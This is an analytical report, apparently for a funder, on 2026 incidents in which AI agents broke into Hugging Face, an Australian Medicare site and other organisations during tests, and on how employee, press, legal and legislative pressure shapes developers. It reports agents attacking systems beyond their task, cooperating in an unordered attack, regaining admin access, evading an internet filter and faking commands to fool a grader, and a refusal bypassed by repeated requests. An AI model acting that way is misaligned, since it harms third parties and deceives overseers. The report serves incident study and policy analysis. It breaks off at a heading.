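OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, though that would have delayed some results. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the test would presumably have stopped.

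They could also have monitored the agents' reasoning, which the models write out as they work. OpenAI already had automated monitors for this but had used them mainly on agents that write code for its staff. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already let one test continue after an alarm.

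A third option was to give the agents clearer instructions. OpenAI's commercial products include standing instructions that tell a model to stay within its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by more than 99%. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking because it wanted to measure hacking ability, but an instruction to stay inside the test would probably not have hidden much of that ability.

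Finally, OpenAI could have looked for broken tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and the test's creators have said that some of these may be impossible. The 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may be very hard rather than impossible, so removing them all would make the test less informative. But OpenAI could have limited how long agents worked on them, since agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they had been trying.

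All this is easier to see afterwards. Models often find unintended ways to pass tests, and a company that stopped work at every odd result would get very little done. This is a reasonable defence of the decision on 27 June. It is a weaker defence of the restart on 7 July, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over an internal server. Staff repaired the flaws they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were cooperating. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

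Nobody outside OpenAI has published an investigation of why the early warnings failed. The outside researchers spent six days at the company, and their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they write that the text notes any important removals. They also write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

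One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators, by law if companies refuse. METR has since asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Without such an investigation, most of the evidence that OpenAI was careless comes from OpenAI itself. The company deserves credit for providing it, but it still decides which of its mistakes to examine.

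### The 84 days before Australia heard

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It then turned to the Medicare site, where it read some internal files and created a small test file.

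The agent gained access on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. (It was already 19 June in Australia, so by a Canberra clock the gap was 83 days.)

OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of past misbehaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). By then it had gone unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI took another 30 to tell the victim. If a law had required the company to notify victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach, Australia would have heard by day 57 instead of on day 84. Better monitoring could have saved up to 54 days, twice the 27 saved by that deadline, so a campaign for faster reporting should probably ask for both.

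ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". But in July, OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a possible connection the day it found one. It published a notice the next day and added to it on 29 July and 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such updates are not a failure if the company dates and explains them. OpenAI could have sent Australia an equally provisional warning in August, but it had less reason to hurry because no victim had gone public and nobody was looking for a culprit.

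As with encryption flaws, a developer may have good reason to delay making a breach public until the victim has fixed the weakness. That reason doesn't apply to telling the victim privately. OpenAI's reporting policy, released on 16 September, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". The six reports released with the policy did not appear to include the Medicare case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

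The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, checked the address once a day and often received hoaxes. They found the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to verify it on Monday. The national cyber-defence agency learned of the email on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it was sent, and the public heard on 24 September.

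Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the company's procedures were not good enough. The minister responsible for the public service conceded that the government could have managed the inbox better. A staffed phone line and an agreed list of people to call would have prevented most of the government's part of the delay. These preparations would cost very little and would help whichever company's agent caused the next breach.

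### Who noticed, and what limited the harm?

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions missing at OpenAI | A firm rule for stopping suspicious tests; wider monitoring of agents' reasoning; overlapping limits on internet access | Safeguards that its public models normally have; a prompt review of what agents had done |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When the developer told the victim | 9 days after the attack began, on the day it found the connection | 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it |
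| What limited the harm | The agents' narrow aim; many test runs ending on 12 July; Hugging Face cutting off access on 13 July | The agent's narrow aim; no patient records on the site |

In July, the victim noticed the attack first, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim's public announcement, even though OpenAI held the logs. In the Medicare case, the government's systems missed the breach altogether, and *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that investigators will ask why. Victims' own monitoring is therefore useful but not enough.

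Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but its systems did not rank them highly enough or combine them in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators also had a problem that few emergency plans would have covered. When they tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, safeguards against hacking blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. A foundation could help hospitals and small agencies do this for very little money.

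The damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. They also copied some of Hugging Face's private code and obtained passwords for its databases and internal messages. An attacker who wanted to hurt the company's users could have done far more with the same access.

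The agents' aims seem to have protected Hugging Face at least as much as its defences did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Luck may also have helped, since many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut them off, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The decision to keep patient records off the Medicare site would have limited the harm even from a hostile agent, so it is better evidence for preparedness than anything in the Hugging Face case.

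OpenAI's shutdown gives a rough idea of how long containment takes under favourable conditions, since the models ran on the company's own computers and its staff had every reason to cooperate. On 19 July, staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alarm. They reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The later steps were probably less urgent, so OpenAI may have been able to finish in less than ten days. Still, it seems optimistic to plan on a developer finding every copy of a model within an hour.

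Restarting safely was also difficult. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

None of this shows how well anyone would contain an AI system that was trying to spread, hide or kill people. There is some reason to worry about hiding, because in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. These deceptions were all small and aimed at an automated grader. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Even so, investigators who read a transcript should check it against a separate record of what the machine did.

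One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. It is fair to call it a major warning shot, because 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. But the attack ended without lasting damage, so it is weak evidence for the forecast that it could be the last warning.

### Every case happened in a test

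On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that they dated back to April. A developer with a strong reputation for caution had therefore made a basic mistake, and the public did not hear about it for up to three months or so.

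The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one test, or about one run in twelve. A software project's maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted. Human review is an old, inexpensive defence, and it worked here. It would be less reliable if a volunteer had to check hundreds of submissions a week.

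All four cases happened during tests of AI agents, and testing is one of the precautions that campaigners most often demand. Longer tests with weaker safeguards give a better picture of what a model can do, but they also give it more opportunities to escape. A campaign that won more testing without more secure testing could make such incidents more likely. Campaigners who ask for longer tests should also ask how the developer isolates them, who watches them and who has the authority to stop them.

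The incidents all come from tests, so they provide little evidence about criminals who misuse a model or about open-weight models that nobody monitors. They also cannot show how often agents break out. The British figure is a rate for one test under one set of conditions, and the other cases are known because a company or its victim found and reported them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of past runs. A developer that has never done such a review might have nothing to disclose, however many breaches its agents have caused.

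## How does outside pressure change what developers do, and what has it won?

The Hugging Face breach showed that a leading developer can neglect precautions it already knows how to take. The foundation's second applicant, the team of investigators and lawyers, wants to make developers face consequences for such neglect.

### The four parts of a campaign

Successful pressure usually combines a demand, a consequence the company wants to avoid, someone who can agree to the demand, and a way to check that the company keeps its promise.

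A dispute at OpenAI in May 2024 had all four. Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Critics demanded that it drop the threat. By refusing, OpenAI would have lost the trust of its current staff, who could expect to leave one day with shares of their own. Its executives could concede without asking anyone, and within about a week they began releasing former employees from the agreements. The releases were easy to check because the people released could confirm them in public.

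Many safety demands lack at least one of these parts. "Take the risks more seriously" is too vague to check. "Do not restart a test after a serious alarm until the head of security signs off" is much better, but outsiders cannot see whether the company complies, so the campaign would also need an employee or an outside evaluator with access to the records.

A company gives way when it expects refusing to cost more than conceding. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model by a month would cost $200 million. Twenty researchers threaten to leave unless the company delays, and each would cost $30 million to replace. If executives think there is a 25% chance that the researchers mean it, the expected cost of refusing is $150 million, so they refuse. At 40%, it is $240 million, so they delay. A campaign can therefore win by making the same threat more believable.

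The same calculation explains why concessions can fade. Once the researchers turn to another issue, they are less likely to leave over this one, and the company can save money by quietly shortening the next delay.

### Six channels

| Channel | What the company could lose | Who can concede | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Scarce researchers and future recruits | Executives | Staff who see the work |
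| Journalists and critics | Its reputation with everyone else in this table | Executives | Inside sources, readers of published documents |
| Customers | Sales | Executives | The customer, if the contract allows audits |
| Investors and insurers | Cheap capital, insurance cover | The board and chief executive | Shareholders, insurers' inspectors |
| Courts | Damages, or the freedom to continue | The company in a settlement, or a judge | The court |
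| Legislatures | Fines, or permission to train or release a model | Lawmakers | A regulator |

Employees have the most direct influence over a developer. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Staff can evidently reverse even a board's decision to fire its chief executive. But they used that power to restore an executive when a planned share sale stood to make many of them rich, and they have not used it on the same scale to win a safety precaution.

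Recruits can also put pressure on developers, more quietly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

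Amodei has an interest in claiming this effect, since it is part of his case for building frontier AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that mattered little to them. Rivals would then overestimate its importance, which helps the campaign only until they notice. The effect is also limited because a company full of people who do not believe in the risks would face little pressure from its staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says he thinks such people would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, partly because they could recruit everyone who wanted to be at the frontier and win.

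Journalists and critics usually put pressure on a company indirectly. They tell employees, customers and officials what it has done, and those people penalize it. This makes journalism and criticism useful to every other form of pressure, but also makes their effect hard to measure.

Customers can demand precautions that protect them. A bank could refuse to use an AI agent unless the developer promised to report any break-in within 72 hours. The bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a pandemic or an escaped system, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

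Investors have become more important since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. Before the listing, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published an essay announcing a training delay of at least six weeks, and the shares closed 15.9% higher, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors clearly did not panic about the delay, but they may not have welcomed it either, because the same essay said that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own. That remark lowered the share prices of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*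 (2026), and it could equally have raised Anthropic's.

Insurers could charge careless developers more or require inspections. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and a company can lose only what it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, neither has a further financial reason to limit the number of deaths.

Courts are slow, but a lawsuit can quickly change what a developer does, even before trial. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and a week later the company announced that it would introduce parental controls for ChatGPT. Campaigners trying to prevent a catastrophe have no early victim who can sue, so they have to ask a judge to act before any harm occurs. Actualno reports one such lawsuit, which seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. American judges usually want plaintiffs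 to show a concrete injury or a definite threat of one, which will be difficult here.

Only legislatures can bind every developer in their territory, including those that do not mind losing idealistic staff, but they are slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and California did not pass its "relatively light touch" transparency law, Senate Bill 53, until September 2025.

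### Wiblin's case and Anthropic's draft bill

That delay is central to Rob Wiblin's argument for building up the faster channels. In a piece of 3 November 2026, he argues that events are moving so quickly that there will often be no time to wait for a law, so the public and experts need to be able to respond to bad conduct with immediate outrage. He wants more employees who object, more investigative journalists, and more specialists who can explain exactly what a company has done wrong. Their leverage would come from the companies' fear of losing staff.

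Wiblin's main example is a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and quietly shown around Congress until somebody leaked it in October. The bill would have let the government halt dangerous training, but officials would have found that power very hard to use. The Commerce Secretary would have had to approve the case personally and take it to a single court in Washington. The judge would have owed the government no deference, and any order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would have met the bill's test of a "present or impending" danger.

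The draft also listed the power to halt a model among the powers states would lose. That clause had no effect because of a drafting gap, but Wiblin reasonably asks why it was included.

He also gives the best defence of the bill. Some officials in the Trump administration are hostile to Anthropic, and a looser test could let them threaten to halt its training to extract political favours, while ignoring dangerous work elsewhere. A high bar protects against that, but it also protects a reckless company. Wiblin suggests two ways around this: states could keep the power to act, or state attorneys general could bring cases to the same court, so that a single unwilling official could not block all action.

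The outcry had some effect. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought that Anthropic's first attempts to explain itself made matters worse, and that Amodei's later response was better but still left the situation "troubling". One of the company's top lobbyists promised to revise the bill, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). On 30 November Amodei then published five principles for federal legislation that differ a good deal from the draft:

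| | Leaked draft | Principles of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could halt training | The Commerce Secretary, through one federal court | A public authority, following set procedures |
| On what grounds | An imminent risk, if nothing less restrictive would work | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities |
| State laws | No state rules requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports | Federal law as a minimum, with states free to go further "in most areas" |

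This is probably the clearest case of 2026 in which pressure changed a developer's position. No accident had given Anthropic a reason to rewrite its bill. The company had already promised to revise the language on state laws when Wiblin's piece came out on election day, so it was not reacting to the election result.

The November principles are harder to attribute to outside pressure. By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics of AI regulation to change when they take over in January. A bill that overrode state laws may have seemed to have no chance of passing, whatever Anthropic's critics said.

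It was also a limited win. Amodei had publicly fought an attempt to override state laws in 2025, so critics largely got Anthropic to return to a position it had already held. The words "in most areas" leave open whether a state could halt training, which was Wiblin's main concern. And the change was to a proposal for a law, so it made no model safer in the meantime.

### Should AI staff organise?

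If companies mostly fear their staff, employees might achieve more by acting together than by resigning individually. Astral Codex Ten sets out a plan for this, based on American labour law. The law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, even if they haven't won a ballot or called themselves a union. A company may not fire people for joining such a group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions.

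Those conditions cover more than pay. They plausibly include safety team staffing and whistleblower protection, and they might include *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors, because it would automate the researchers' jobs. A strike over a danger to the outside world would not have the same protection. The article argues that this difference matters little, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and a company could hardly replace dozens of them at once.

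The boldest part of the plan concerns agreements between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic might do it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike against the same design. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other would adopt it first. Competition law makes it risky for the companies to agree on this directly, but according to the article, negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. The article also says, though, that this example may be on the edge of legality, particularly if it looked like a private deal between the two chief executives.

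Organised staff could also hold their company to its promises, many of which lack any check. For example, they could demand that it give independent evaluators access by a certain date.

Employees who want to put pressure on their company by striking or quitting face serious difficulties. American labour law does not protect supervisors, who may include senior researchers who direct others. Many employees own shares that would lose value in a long strike. The people who make a company's models more capable would hurt it most by leaving, but they may be less worried than their colleagues in safety. Staff also have limited time to act, because their bargaining power will fall as AI systems take over more of their work. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin in 2027.

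OpenAI showed how exposed individuals are when it dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October. Wiblin reports that it gave each a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings and later referred to a larger, unspecified breach of trust. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI had accused them of leaking details of experiments with a design that makes models harder to monitor. In the article's view, the accusations were probably false and the company wanted to make a point. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and any company may dismiss people who leak its secrets. But the dismissals came only weeks after OpenAI had publicly promised more openness, and they must have made other employees more wary.

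They are evidence against a simple version of Wiblin's theory, in which companies are too afraid of losing safety-minded staff to mistreat them. OpenAI was evidently willing to lose these three. The index of articles by 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the three as working on how to monitor models, and lists new clauses "gagging staff" among the autumn's scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Legal help would cost the foundation little. Psst, a nonprofit, already advises technology workers who are thinking of resigning or speaking out. Such advice can matter a great deal because employees make avoidable mistakes. Some complain internally and then leak the same complaint, which makes them easy to identify. To find leakers, companies also check how often each person opened a leaked document.

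### The pledges and pauses of 2026

Employees had already acted together in July, with support from company leaders, in their open letter on pacing AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who had signed by the first day, and Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. The employees asked nothing of the companies, so endorsing it committed them to very little. But the letter probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, which they began to do in September.

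On 12 September Amodei published the first part of his essay and committed Anthropic to accepting *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised the same within days, which looks like the competition in good conduct that Amodei describes. Both companies were also under suspicion after their agents broke into other organisations' computers, and each stood to gain from an outsider who could vouch for it.

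Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Incidents explain the pause better than campaigning does. The Press Trust of India reported that, by OpenAI's account, the company paused because an agent had got past a filter on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Public anger may have affected how long OpenAI paused and how openly it spoke about it, but OpenAI had just lost control of an agent twice and had good reasons of its own to stop.

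On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies may have signed because they feared something stricter, in which case pressure won the accord. But the accord could make a law less likely by giving politicians a reason to wait.

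Two months later, Anthropic postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and protect its parameters from theft. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay will continue if safety work is unsatisfactory in January.

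Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and it now trains its most sensitive models on restricted groups of machines. It is trying out a rule that nobody may use a model that advances the frontier for research on making the next one more capable until 14 days after training.

Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. That leaves outside pressure, conviction and self-interest, all of which are plausible. The Associated Press writes that pressure on the industry had grown after models seemed to evade human instructions. Weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. But Anthropic had also just sold $81 billion of shares, and it had strong commercial reasons to protect its parameters, which are among its most valuable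 property. An outsider cannot separate these motives, so a funder should give campaigners only part of the credit.

The delay is also smaller than it sounds. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Actualno notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that same month. Outsiders also can't easily tell when training would otherwise have begun, since large projects often start late. An evaluator can check the 14-day rule more easily, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, about 60 days.

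A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI systems may become, and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing. About eight weeks before the statement, OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers who worked on that problem.

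This is a weak concession to pressure. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It has begun to publish its own figures, a real disclosure because competitors can use them. But Pachocki concedes that developers calculate perplexity in different ways, so the figures are hard to compare. The statement gives no threshold at which OpenAI would stop, and UA.News notes that it does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

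Some critics wanted much more from both companies. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar responds to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

### What the law requires

The states have passed the strongest laws so far. California's Senate Bill 53 sets rules on reporting incidents, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. Wiblin says that Anthropic's draft bill would have undone most of what the three states had achieved.

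In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that much of the industry had opposed, and legislators later settled for a milder one, Senate Bill 53. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares, so the fine alone will not deter developers. The law helps more by forcing companies to make public statements that employees, journalists and lawyers can hold them to.

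Even that works only if the statements describe what the company does. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with Senate Bill 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He expects less scrupulous companies to find risk reports easy to game. The foundation's investigators could compare such documents with each other and with what employees report.

There is no comparable federal law. Stanton writes that legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead in dismissing calls for regulation. The new Congress may pass a bill, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The lack of a federal law is the pressure strategy's most important failure, coming after a year with more incidents, resignations and public alarm than any before it. Amodei himself argues that only legislation can make every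 company comply.

His support for regulation could also be self-serving. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules to hold back competitors. UA.News contrasts this with the economist Alex Tabarrok's view that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. The leaked draft doesn't fully fit either view, because Anthropic was working out of sight, but on a bill that would have made it harder to stop any developer, including its competitors.

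### Do companies keep their promises?

Since Congress has passed no law, most of what campaigners have won is promises, which developers have kept unevenly. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from leading companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

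A company that had excellent security and said nothing about it would also score zero, so the study may understate what companies did. But outsiders can't rely on a promise without public evidence that it was kept. Three years after those commitments, Amodei gave protecting model parameters as one of his two main reasons for delaying training.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for preparing for existential risks. The grades are experts' judgements, and the institute has a cause to promote, but they give employees and journalists a simple way to compare companies.

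The embedded evaluators are an early test of the newer promises. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He still thinks the arrangement is doing some good. METR's researchers, for example, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff before estimating how fast its models were improving.

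Campaigns against battery cages for hens have a longer record. Starting in the mid-2010s, animal charities pressed hundreds of supermarkets, restaurants and hotel chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and campaigned publicly against those that refused. The Open Wing Alliance, the coalition behind many of these campaigns, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. In the United States, the share of hens outside cages rose from about 10% in the mid-2010s to about 40% in 2024.

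Those figures should be discounted somewhat, because the campaigners did the counting and laws in California, Massachusetts and other states forced part of the change. Many of the largest American pledges were not due until 2025, and several big grocers postponed or weakened theirs. Egg pledges were also easier to keep than AI pledges are likely to be, because a supermarket can pass the extra cost on to shoppers and lose few of them, while a developer that delays a model by six weeks may lose its lead.

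The 89% and the 53% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much better egg companies behaved. But the egg campaigners asked for pledges with a date and a result that an outsider could verify, and they kept publishing the names of companies that fell behind. AI campaigners could copy both methods. For embedded evaluators, they would ask each developer to say by what date evaluators will start, which records they may read and whether they can publish without permission, then report every few months on who has complied. A small team could do this for years on a fraction of $10 million.

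## Does more care at the pressured companies lower the total risk?

A campaign can persuade an AI company to become safer and still fail to lower the total risk, because customers, investors and researchers can move to a rival that takes fewer precautions. Similarly, a supermarket that stops selling eggs from caged hens helps no hens if its shoppers buy the same eggs elsewhere. The foundation wants to lower the total risk, so it has to subtract any risk added by rivals from the reduction at the pressured company.

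### An invented example

Suppose the companies that respond to pressure cause 70% of the risk from AI and their rivals cause the other 30%. A campaign gets the pressured companies to cut their part by a fifth, which removes 14 points from the total. The rivals gain ground as a result, and their part grows by a quarter, which adds 7.5 points. The total risk falls by 6.5 points, less than half of the reduction at the pressured companies.

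This would make pressure less effective relative to preparedness. In the earlier example with two hazards, the pressure grant made each hazard 20% less likely to start and reduced risk by 1.55 points, compared with 1.6 for preparedness. If the grant made each hazard only 6.5% less likely to start, it would reduce risk by 0.5 points.

To find out when a campaign does harm, call the pressured companies' share of the hazard *s*, the proportion by which they cut it *c*, and the proportion by which the rivals' part grows *r*:

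net reduction = *s* × *c* − (1 − *s*) × *r*

When *s* is 70%, the result turns negative once *r* is more than 2⅓ times *c*. A cut of a fifth therefore raises the total risk if the rivals' part grows by more than about 47%. The next table shows the effects of changing one assumption at a time, in points of the original total.

| Assumption | Pressured companies | Rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
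| Original example | −14 | +7.5 | −6.5 |
| Rivals' part grows by half | −14 | +15 | +1 |
| Pressured companies cause only half of the hazard | −10 | +12.5 | +2.5 |
| Pressured companies cut their part by only a tenth | −7 | +7.5 | +0.5 |
| Rivals copy the precautions and cut their part by a tenth | −14 | −3 | −17 |

Small changes in the assumptions can make the campaign harmful, but its effect can also be larger than it looks if the rivals become more careful too. Nobody has measured *s*, *c* or *r*, but there is some evidence about each.

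### How far behind are the rivals?

The rivals' share of the risk depends partly on how soon they can match the leaders. Researchers know most about open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models' lag in hacking ability alone at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, independently found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a Claude model released four months earlier, in February.

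Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer figure, an October finding on hacking that used GLM-5.3, the next version. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives another, the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight score on a general index of ability.

| Published in 2026 | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
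| July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December | General | 93 days | Raschka |

The two hacking figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. The December figure depends on the day it was calculated. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that.

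These figures may understate the real lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka says that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. But AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

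For several months, then, only the leaders can cause the newest dangers. After that, anyone can run a similar model, often with no working safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which another Chinese model helped with attacks without resistance.

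An older model can still do damage where defenders are slow. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

The pressured companies' share of the risk is therefore likely to differ between hazards. Suppose they cause 90% of the risk from loss of control, because a system that nobody could stop would probably appear at the frontier first, but only 40% of the risk from misuse. Weighted by the risks in the two-hazard example, their share averages about 70%. If they again cut their part by a fifth and the rivals' part grows by a quarter, the risk from loss of control falls by 15.5%, but the risk from misuse rises by 7%. The campaign would lower the total risk but make a biological attack more likely.

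### Anthropic's changed pledge

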